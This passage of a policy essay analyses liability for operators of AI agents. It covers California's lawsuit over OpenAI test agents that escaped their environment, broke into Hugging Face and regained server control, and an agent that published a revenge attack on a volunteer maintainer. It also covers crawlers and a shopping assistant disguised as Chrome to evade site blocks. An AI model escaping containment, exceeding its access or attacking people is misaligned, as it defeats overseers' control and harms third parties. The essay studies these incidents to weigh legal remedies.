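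On 20 July OpenAI's staff were following up the previous day's alert when they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face again and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. These matches showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

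Chocron and colleagues observe that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene. The companies found the link because both happened to be investigating and were willing to compare evidence, and by then the attack had been over for a week. A log search like the one Chocron and colleagues propose might have found the source sooner, if Hugging Face had known to ask OpenAI and OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

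### What California says was foreseeable

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out.

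The complaint also states that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, OpenAI's own alert came first and its staff then contacted Hugging Face. In both versions, OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening.

OpenAI has since told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. Other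 ways of counting violations could produce a much larger sum, but the orders may well matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The technical report attributes the incident to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible exercises, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their tasks.

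If every major lab has identified the problem, as Pusateri replied, OpenAI can hardly say that nobody could have expected it. The reply is a better answer to the charge of carelessness, because it suggests that other companies had not solved the problem either. But courts don't always accept common practice as a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, even though most tug owners had not yet adopted radios.

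By July OpenAI had good reason to expect another escape, because agents had already reached the internet in May and taken over an internal server in June. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case, described by OpenAI a day earlier, of a model that escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub. Hundreds of agents working together would have been harder to foresee. Cotra, quoted in Defense One (2026), judged the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones.

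Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The staff on call in June had to judge an alert without knowing what would follow, whereas Bonta's lawyers can choose the alerts that turned out to matter. This excuses the decision on 27 June more than it excuses resuming the tests on 7 July, because staff had found two days earlier that agents controlled a server.

### Foreseeability in negligence law

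California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for negligence, so the case may end without a ruling on what a reasonable operator would have foreseen. A victim seeking compensation would usually have to address that question. To win a negligence claim, the victim must show that the operator owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

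Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable operator could have expected that kind of harm before it happened. Foreseeability affects how much care the law requires, because nobody has to guard against a danger that a reasonable person wouldn't have thought of. It also limits which consequences a careless person is liable for. An operator who never thought about a risk can still be liable if a reasonable person would have expected it.

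Judge Learned Hand put the required level of care into a simple formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a drifting barge. A person is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of causing a £50,000 loss, and an approval rule costing £300 would prevent it. The expected loss is £1,000, so the operator should adopt the rule. If a reasonable operator would have put the chance at one in a million, the expected loss would be five pence, and leaving out the rule would not be negligent.

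The law usually requires an operator to foresee only the kind of harm an agent might cause, not the particular act that causes it. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, and an explosion badly burned one of them. The House of Lords held the workers' employer responsible because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children, even if an explosion wasn't.

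This reply is persuasive against OpenAI. The company only had to expect that agents with strong hacking skills and few safeguards might break into computers outside the test. It didn't need to predict that they would use a message board or target Hugging Face. The unexpected scale would be a weak defence in a negligence case, since a careless person generally has to pay for the full extent of a foreseeable kind of harm.

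The reply is less decisive for MJ Rathbun's operator, because whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes it. An operator who gives an opinionated agent a blog and tells it to respond as it likes could expect it to publish something hurtful about somebody. Few people in early February 2026 would have expected it to research a volunteer's record and publish an attack in revenge for a rejected change. Since everyone knows that software can go wrong, almost anything an agent does is foreseeable under a broad enough description, but almost nothing is under a narrow enough one.

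Publicity about earlier incidents also changes what a reasonable operator should expect. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies on a similar theory in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups say news reports after July described the companies investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of such events. These are one side's allegations, but with so much publicity, an AI company would struggle to call the next escape a surprise. A hobbyist who runs one agent could more plausibly claim not to have known.

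Foreseeing a kind of harm helps an operator only if some precaution works against it. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found on the software server, and the agents then used a different one that nobody had known about. A court might consider those repairs reasonable, or it might expect the company to have cut the agents off from the network until it understood what had happened. A stronger precaution was available, since OpenAI imposed much stricter limits after 20 July, though it said they slowed its research.

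Some victims would lose a negligence suit even if the harm was foreseeable and easy to prevent. Courts are often reluctant to make a careless person pay strangers for purely financial losses, as opposed to injuries or damaged property. A maintainer who spent a weekend reviewing unwanted code might recover nothing for that time.

### When more care can't help

Under negligence law, people are liable only if they weren't careful enough, but accidents also depend on how much of a risky activity people do. The economist Steven Shavell developed this point in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Somebody who drives carefully still has a small chance of hitting a pedestrian, and driving twice as far roughly doubles it. Careful drivers don't pay for such accidents under negligence, so liability gives them no reason to drive less. Under strict liability, drivers pay for the harm they cause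 however careful they were, so they have to consider whether each journey is worth the risk.

The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose a company can run up to four of them. Supervising one costs £100 a month and reduces its expected harm to strangers from £400 to £150, and no further care would help. Each additional agent is worth less to the company than the one before. The table shows the company's monthly gain from each agent if it supervises them properly and victims always recover what the law allows.

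| Agent | Value to the company | Gain under negligence | Gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | £600 | £500 | £350 |
| Second | £400 | £300 | £150 |
| Third | £240 | £140 | −£10 |
| Fourth | £130 | £30 | −£120 |

Under negligence, the company runs all four agents, and strangers bear £600 of harm a month. Under strict liability, it runs only two, which halves the harm, and it pays for the remaining £300. It drops the third and fourth agents because they cost more than they are worth once it has to pay for the harm they do, not because it has become better at predicting what its agents will do.

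A company could also keep all four agents and give them narrower powers. It might let an agent draft posts but not publish them, or read a website no more than once an hour. The company can set these limits without predicting which post would defame somebody or which visit would overload a server. A court applying negligence law could also find the company careless for leaving out such a limit, but it will rarely ask whether the company should have run an agent for that purpose at all.

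Attribution affects the company's choices under both rules. If victims recover their losses only one time in ten, an unsupervised agent costs the company an expected £40 a month, less than the £100 supervision would cost. The company would then run all four agents without supervision under either rule, and the harm would rise to £1,600 a month. If better tracing raised the chance of recovery to one in two, the company would supervise its agents under either rule. Strict liability would also make it give up the fourth agent, because supervision and expected payments would come to £175, more than the £130 the agent is worth.

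Naming operators can reduce harm even when more supervision wouldn't, provided the law makes them pay for the harm that supervision can't prevent, as strict liability does. Under negligence, a named operator has a reason to take the care a court would require, but little financial reason to do more. Strict liability should also encourage more victims to sue, because they don't have to prove what the operator should have foreseen. They still have to prove that the agent caused the harm, which may be difficult when several agents were involved.

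Strict liability also has disadvantages. An operator would pay for all the harm but often receive only part of the benefit. Somebody whose agent fixes bugs in free software helps thousands of users who pay nothing, and might switch the agent off to avoid occasionally paying damages. Victims may also take less care. A theatre that could easily stop excessive visits by changing a setting has less reason to do so if it can always claim the money back, though courts can reduce payments to careless victims.

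The common law mostly reserves strict liability for special cases such as blasting and keeping wild animals. Courts might extend it to agents that can hack into other companies' computers. They are unlikely to extend it to an agent that compares ticket prices, so applying it to ordinary agents would probably require legislation.

### When the named person had little control

Tracing an action to a named person can also put the blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can end up taking the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

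One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. They made the accident worse by acting on that belief and received much of the blame, but blaming them alone overlooks the people who designed the panel.

Compulsory registration could create similar scapegoats. Suppose a company assigns a junior employee to oversee agents that take 2,000 actions a day, and enters the employee's name in the register. An eight-hour day without breaks leaves 14.4 seconds per action. When an agent harms somebody, the company can blame the employee who approved the action. Being named gives the employee a strong reason to supervise well, but not enough time to do it. It may also reduce the exposure of the company, which could hire more reviewers or run fewer agents.

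Operators still chose to deploy their agents. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes Bonta as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." OpenAI decided which safeguards to remove, how many agents to launch and when to resume the tests. Rathbun's operator decided to give an agent a public blog and leave it alone. Neither could control each action, but both could have chosen not to run the agents.

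That reply doesn't work against the junior employee, who may have had no say in whether the agents ran. It would also be unfair to blame the break-in on whoever was on call at OpenAI on 27 June, because other people had designed the tests and later restarted them. California has sensibly sued the organisations. The reply is also weaker against a customer whose phone company adds an agent to an existing app and switches it on by default. Shavell's analysis suggests that the law should instead normally name whoever decides how many agents run and what powers they have, and gains from running more of them.

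### Telling the operator about the first harm

Attribution also lets a victim tell the operator that the agent is doing harm. An operator who couldn't have foreseen the first incident can then prevent another.

Suppose Ms Hall's agent crashes a theatre's booking page every night for a month while collecting prices. She sees only a complete list of prices each morning, so she doesn't know about the crashes. If the theatre can reach her after the first one, she can fix the agent and prevent the other 29. She may do so because she doesn't want to hurt the theatre, even if nobody could make her pay.

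The Hugging Face case suggests that an earlier message could have prevented a second incident. OpenAI's tests continued after the agents' attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used access material left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator control of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face had been able to identify OpenAI by the time it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI could have stopped the tests three days before the agents regained control. Once OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym from running, and within three days it reported having shut down all work involving that family of models.

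An operator who has received a detailed complaint can also no longer say in court that harm of that kind was unforeseeable, which gives even an indifferent operator a reason to act. A traditional common-law rule about dogs works similarly. Owners who had no reason to think a dog dangerous might not have to pay for its first bite, but they became strictly liable for later bites once they knew it was dangerous.

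But the message has to reach a person. Rathbun's operator had told the agent to answer comments itself, so a complaint under one of its pull requests might have received a fluent reply from the agent without any human reading it. Complaints should therefore go to an address that the agent can't answer.

A message may change nothing even if it reaches the right person. Rathbun's operator knew about the angry reaction and let the agent run for six days, and OpenAI resumed its tests two days after its staff found a serious compromise. A message also comes too late to prevent harm that happens only once, such as the theft of private data.

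Some complaints will be false or self-interested. A ticket seller who dislikes price comparison could accuse Ms Hall's agent of overloading a website when it had visited only twice. She could check a complaint against her own records if it gave the times of the visits and a few lines from the theatre's log. A vendor or registry that forwarded the complaint could also record when she received it, so a second theatre could prove she already knew about the problem.

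## Operators who accept the exposure

Some operators are easy to identify, know what their software does to other people, and carry on because they gain more than they expect to lose. Companies that run AI web crawlers are likely examples. These programs copy web pages in bulk to train an AI model or supply it with current information. A crawler usually makes fewer choices than an agent, but the company running it is in much the same position as an agent's operator. Many crawlers give their owner's name with every request, so websites already have some experience of what identification achieves.

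### The load on websites

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, found that the bandwidth it uses for multimedia downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, according to Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers*. In The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, the foundation attributed the growth largely to programs collecting openly licensed images for AI models and called this traffic unprecedented.

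Bots also accounted for 65% of the foundation's most expensive traffic. Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* explains that the foundation has two main data centres and five smaller ones that keep copies of popular pages near readers. People mostly want those pages, so a nearby copy is often enough. Crawlers visit every address they can find, including pages that hardly anybody reads, so their requests are more likely to go to a main data centre, which costs more. *Robots all the way down*, by jsr6720, quotes the foundation's estimate that bots make only about 35% of page views. On those figures, a bot's page view generates about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

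Much of this load is avoidable. Willison points out that Wikipedia offers its content as bulk downloads, and sees no excuse for crawling it.

Smaller sites have less capacity to absorb the traffic. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for software projects, reported in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, costing the site more than $5,000. Drew DeVault, who runs the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (March 2025) that he was spending between 20% and 100% of his working time in any given week fending off crawlers. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* (Weinberg, 2025) found disruption at many online collections, though not all, and that most noticed the bots only once their websites were having problems.

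A crawler's owner gets training data worth far more to it than $5,000, and nobody bills it unless a site notices the traffic, traces it and complains. Search engines also copied pages without paying, but they sent readers in return. Cloudflare calculated that in July 2025 Anthropic's crawlers fetched about 38,000 pages for every visitor Anthropic sent to a website, while Google's fetched about five. Sites that get so few visitors in return have good reason to object, but their objections may cost the crawler's owner almost nothing.

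### What complaints, blocks and charges achieved

A name helps a site's owners complain only if somebody answers. Read the Docs emailed the company whose crawler had taken the 73 terabytes, reported the behaviour as a bug, and was soon discussing repayment with the company. Read the Docs also tried to report a second crawler, which carried a Facebook label and a contact address, but the email bounced.

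Sites can also turn a named crawler away. They list unwanted bots in a public file called robots.txt, which works only if the crawler's owner obeys it. In July 2024 Kyle Wiens, head of the repair-guide site iFixit, complained that Anthropic's crawler had visited the site almost a million times in a day. The visits stopped after iFixit added the crawler to its robots.txt. Sites can also block crawlers through Cloudflare, which doesn't require the owner's cooperation. When Read the Docs blocked AI crawlers this way, traffic to its downloadable files fell by 75%, saving about $1,500 a month.

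Neither remedy deals with crawlers that conceal their owner. DeVault described crawlers that labelled themselves as ordinary browsers and used tens of thousands of network addresses. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that much of an apparent surge in human readers that May and June had come from bots built to avoid detection. After correcting its figures, it found that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year.

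GNOME, an open-source desktop project, tried a defence against crawlers that doesn't depend on knowing who runs them. A program called Anubis makes each visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before it loads a page. The delay is trivial for one reader but adds up for a crawler requesting a million pages. In about two and a half hours in March 2025, GNOME's site received some 81,000 requests, and only 3% passed. That August, however, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that crawlers had started solving the puzzles, so their owners were spending the extra computing time and continuing to crawl.

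Some sites have begun to charge for their content. In July 2025, Cloudflare launched a trial scheme that lets websites charge crawlers for access. The crawler has to identify itself so that Cloudflare knows whom to bill. Wikimedia sells a faster, better-organised feed of its content, and in January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity among the customers. These companies could have kept crawling for free, but they presumably paid because the feed was better, and perhaps because they expected free crawling to become harder.

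Naming helped sites when the crawler's owner responded to complaints or when the site's blocks worked. It helped much less when the owner could ignore a complaint or send the same crawler without a label.

### Perplexity's undeclared crawlers

The AI search company Perplexity has faced accusations of doing that. In 2024 the magazine Wired reported that Perplexity had used an unpublished network address to copy pages from sites owned by Wired's publisher, which were trying to block it. A news story reposted by Awesome Capital (2024) adds that the Guardian, Forbes and the New York Times had detected the same address. Perplexity called Wired's report inaccurate and said that its official crawler obeyed robots.txt. heise online's *Perplexity violates AWS guidelines* reports that Amazon's cloud business, which rents servers to Perplexity, investigated because its terms require customers to obey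 robots.txt.

Cloudflare made a more detailed accusation against Perplexity in August 2025. Its engineers created new websites that no search engine had listed, told all bots to stay away, and then asked Perplexity questions about the sites, which it answered in detail. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's official crawler, requests arrived from other addresses, labeled as an ordinary Chrome browser, at a rate of 3 to 6 million a day across Cloudflare's network. In the same test, OpenAI's ChatGPT read the robots.txt file and stopped. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic.

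Perplexity answered that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it is different from crawling, much as a browser differs from a search engine's robot. It also said that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from another company, Browserbase, for Perplexity's. Perplexity used Browserbase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

The first answer is partly convincing, because fetching one page for one reader puts little load on a site. But it doesn't explain why a request that didn't come from a person using Chrome was labeled as Chrome, and an accurate label would have let each site decide whether to allow the request. Cloudflare's test is good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages from sites that had refused it, but much weaker evidence of how often this happened. Cloudflare had launched its charging scheme a month earlier, so it stood to gain from alarm about crawlers that hide their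 identity.

### Amazon, Perplexity and Meta

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity grew out of a similar complaint about Perplexity's shopping assistant, Comet. *Demand to Cease and Desist*, by Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025), traces the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts of its own. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon found Comet logging in to customers' accounts while presenting itself as Google Chrome, and asked Perplexity to identify it. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* dates Amazon's first technical barrier to 19 August. According to Amazon, Perplexity took less than 24 hours to release a version that got around it.

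Amazon therefore knew whose assistant it was dealing with, and had told the company's executives to stop. But it lacked a label on each visit that would have let it recognise the assistant and refuse it. Kaba counts the work of tracing Comet and rebuilding the barriers among Amazon's losses. He also warns that the assistant may miss a better price or delivery option, and says security researchers have shown how criminals could hijack it to steal data.

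Perplexity called the threats bullying. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity argues that its assistant does only what a logged-in customer asks, that passwords stay on the customer's device, and that Amazon really wants to show people advertisements. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* puts Amazon's advertising revenue at roughly $68.6 billion in 2025 and quotes Perplexity's remark that agents "don't have eyeballs". PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* describes Amazon's own agent, Buy For Me, which buys products from other companies' websites.

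The injunction that Amazon won in March 2026 also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The appeals court lifted the order, relying on a technical account that Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, so those servers never contact Amazon directly. The court also said an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost.

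The case is now back in the trial court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's allegation that evidence from Perplexity's servers contradicts what the company told the judges. If this evidence concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, it could matter a good deal, because much of the ruling rested on the technical description.

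Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's agent Muse the evening before. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, and Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing. Manic (2026) observes in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon couldn't exclude Muse through robots.txt because Muse had no label to list there. Amazon instead relied on its conditions of use and showed Muse's users a warning. The signatures that DataDome noticed on some of Muse's requests appeared about three weeks later. Nobody has shown that the block caused this, but it is consistent with the idea that exclusion makes companies identify their agents.

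Companies also have a reason not to label their agents honestly, because an honest label makes an agent easier to block. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents as well as Meta's. A company will hesitate to label its agent if it expects the site to refuse every agent, however well behaved.

Perplexity looks like an operator that accepted its exposure. It had a known address, received clear warnings, and kept going through a lawsuit. But it believed its customers had a right to use the assistant, and an appeals court has agreed with part of its argument. Some of the harm Amazon describes is lost advertising, which a shopper might reasonably count as a benefit. An operator who continues after a complaint isn't always causing harm to others for which it should be legally liable.

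### A fine that increased lateness

Penalties can even increase the behaviour they are meant to discourage. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested a small fine for late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel (*A Fine Is a Price*, 2000). The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with the children when parents were late. The parents' contract didn't mention a penalty.

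The researchers counted late parents for four weeks. In the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Lateness at the six centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice its original level, with no such rise at the other four. The six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but lateness stayed at the higher level for the last four weeks of the study.

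Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt that lateness was an imposition on the teacher until the fine made the teacher's extra time seem like a service they could buy. Alternatively, they may have worried about some unknown consequence, such as the centre refusing their child, and learned from the fine that the worst that could happen was a small charge. Both explanations fit the rise, but the second doesn't explain as easily why parents didn't start worrying again when the fine was removed, unless they had concluded that the centre would never do anything severe.

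The experiment's famous result comes from only six centres in one city, and later evidence is a reason not to generalise from it. Ireland introduced a levy of 15 cents on plastic shopping bags in 2002, and Convery, McDonnell and Ferreira (2007) reported that use fell by about 90%. The small charge may have worked so well because shoppers could easily avoid it by bringing a bag and had felt little guilt about the free ones.

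The size of the payment matters too. In another experiment, reported in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave students a 50-question test. Students who were paid nothing per answer got an average of 28 right. Those offered a tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged 23, while those offered a whole shekel averaged nearly 35. Rewards are not fines, but the pattern suggests that a much larger fine at the day-care centres might have worked.

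People seem most likely to treat a penalty as a price when they know the amount beforehand, can easily afford it, and can carry on as before after paying. A penalty that grows with each offence, or leads to exclusion, is harder to see that way. In New York, parking fines have become a cost of delivering parcels, even though anyone can identify the delivery companies' vans by their number plates. A city programme reduces the fines for companies that give up the right to contest them.

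The day-care result is probably more relevant to hobbyists who run agents than to large companies. A hobbyist who feels bad about wasting a maintainer's afternoon might feel less bad after paying a $10 penalty, but guilt probably never restrained a company that crawls millions of sites.

### When a price is enough

Operators still have more reason to be careful if they have to pay. If Ms Hall has to pay each theatre for the load her agent creates, she will check prices less often, even if she feels no obligation to the theatres. If her payments cover the theatres' costs and the information is worth more than that to her, there is no obvious reason to stop her.

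The 10-shekel fine in Haifa might have been closer to a fair price than it looks. Baby-sitters there earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was a reasonable rate for half an hour with one child. The extra lateness might have left everyone better off if the teachers who stayed behind had received the money and been free to refuse it.

To make an operator weigh the full harm, the price has to equal the cost of one more unit of the activity. If the operator pays only part of the time, the price has to be proportionally higher. Read the Docs' bill of $5,000 for 73 terabytes comes to about 7 cents a gigabyte. If a site could identify and charge the crawler for only one gigabyte in four, it would have to charge 28 cents a gigabyte. That price covers only bandwidth, and it should be higher if staff lose a day to the traffic or the site slows down for readers.

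In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something forbidden. He argued that officials should use prices when they can measure the harm, and sanctions when they know what people ought to do but can't easily measure it. Prices suit crawling quite well, since a site can count requests and read its hosting bill. The attack on Shambaugh calls for a sanction, because nobody can put an hourly price on his reputation, and an operator who would pay $500 to publish false claims about him should not be able to buy that right.

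### Operators who can't pay

A large claim has little effect on somebody who doesn't own much. Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a person has $5,000 in assets, a court can order them to pay $1 million but can collect only about $5,000, so they have little more to fear than from a claim for $5,000. Someone who pays for all the harm they cause, as under strict liability, will choose the level of care that minimises

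x + p(x) × min(h, A)

Here x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of harm at that level of care, h is the size of the harm, and A is the person's assets. Once h exceeds A, increasing it further doesn't change the person's choice.

Suppose that supervision costs $100 a month and cuts the monthly chance of a $1 million loss from 2% to 1%. It prevents an average of $10,000 of harm a month. But an operator with $5,000 in assets can lose only that much, so supervision saves them an average of $50 a month, even if victims always trace and sue them. The operator would need more than $10,000 in assets for supervision to save them more than it costs.

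Negligence law reduces this problem for poor operators. An operator who takes the required care owes nothing, so supervision removes the whole expected payment of $100 a month (2% of $5,000) instead of half of it. In this example, the person with $5,000 would just break even by supervising.

Many hobbyists have little to lose in a lawsuit because they own few assets. A company can limit its own losses by running its riskiest agents through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. Courts can sometimes take part of a person's future wages, which raises the most that person can lose, but bankruptcy lowers it again. Penalties that don't depend on wealth, such as a vendor's refusal to serve the person again, still work.

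The usual remedy for operators who can't pay damages is compulsory insurance, which many countries already have for drivers. It ensures that victims get paid, but a fully insured operator has less reason to supervise its agents unless the insurer charges more for poorly supervised ones. Governments could instead make vendors pay when operators can't. Vendors have the money and can quickly suspend a dangerous account, but they may respond by refusing customers who look risky or poor.

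### Employees whose employer pays

An employee may also have little to fear from a penalty if the employer has agreed to cover it. Suppose a company registers its agents in the name of Mr Okoro, a marketing employee. An agent damages a stranger's website, a court orders Okoro to pay $3,000, and the company reimburses him. The law sometimes requires this, as in California, where employers must generally cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs.

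The company now bears the cost, so it still has an incentive to be careful. This can be an improvement, since the company decides how many agents to run and how much time Mr Okoro has to watch them. It can also discipline him if he was careless, though it may not want to if it told him to hurry. But $3,000 might frighten an employee and matters little to a large company, so a fine set for individuals is too small when a company pays it. Regulators could avoid this by fining the company directly, based on its size or its gain.

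Reimbursement may leave Mr Okoro with only the harm to his reputation, which money can't repair. His name may still appear in search results beside the incident, and a future employer may read it.

### Hiding instead of supervising

Operators can respond to a penalty by taking more care or by making themselves harder to find. The economist Arun Malik showed in 1990 that when offenders can spend money to avoid detection, a larger fine gives them a reason to spend more. Operators have several cheap ways to hide, such as running a model at home, replacing the agent's address or using a borrowed account.

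In the earlier worked example, an operator whom victims could always trace had a 2% monthly chance of an incident with an exposure of $16,000, which made the expected penalty $320 a month. Supervision for $100 a month halved that penalty. Suppose the operator can instead spend $30 a month to hide well enough that tracing succeeds only one time in ten. The table shows the total monthly cost of each choice, including the expected penalty.

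| What the operator does | At the original penalty | At ten times the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $320 | $3,200 |
| Supervises the agent | $260 | $1,700 |
| Hides | $62 | $350 |

Hiding is cheapest at both penalty levels, and the heavier penalty greatly widens its advantage over supervision. At the original penalty, supervision would become the better choice only if hiding cost more than $228 a month. A government that wants more supervision may therefore achieve more by making hiding expensive than by raising fines. It could punish hiding separately, or reduce the penalty for operators who identified themselves beforehand. Websites can help by limiting unidentified agents' access, so that hiding is a daily disadvantage.

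Comet was disguised as Chrome to avoid a block rather than a fine. The crawlers that DeVault saw may have been disguised for the same reason, though nobody knows how many of them first crawled under their own names.

### Cautious operators who give up

Some operators would respond to a naming rule by switching their agents off. This is good if an agent does more harm than good, but the operators who quit may not be the ones whose agents cause trouble. Someone who worries that strangers will read their home address, or that a mistake will follow them for years, probably also reads their agent's logs. A reckless operator may not have these worries, and may not register at all.

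In a hypothetical group of 100 hobbyists with agents, ninety are cautious, and their agents each do £5 of harm a month. The other ten are reckless, and their agents each do £200, bringing the monthly total to £2,450. If a naming rule drives off sixty of the cautious operators and nobody else, the harm falls by only £300, or 12%, while most of the useful work disappears. The average harm per agent more than doubles.

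The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured which operators would leave. South Korea's real-name law is weak evidence for the opposite pattern, since some of the people who left the political forum may have been its rudest members. Among agents' operators, either the careful or the careless could be more likely to leave. A maintainer tired of all automated contributions might also be glad to lose even the careful ones.

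The risk is smaller if naming places little burden on careful people. A registry that releases names only after a serious complaint removes much of the fear of harassment. A rule could also exempt agents that only read pages slowly or draft work for their owner to approve. That would spare many cautious hobbyists from registering while still covering an agent with its own blog and permission to publish anything.
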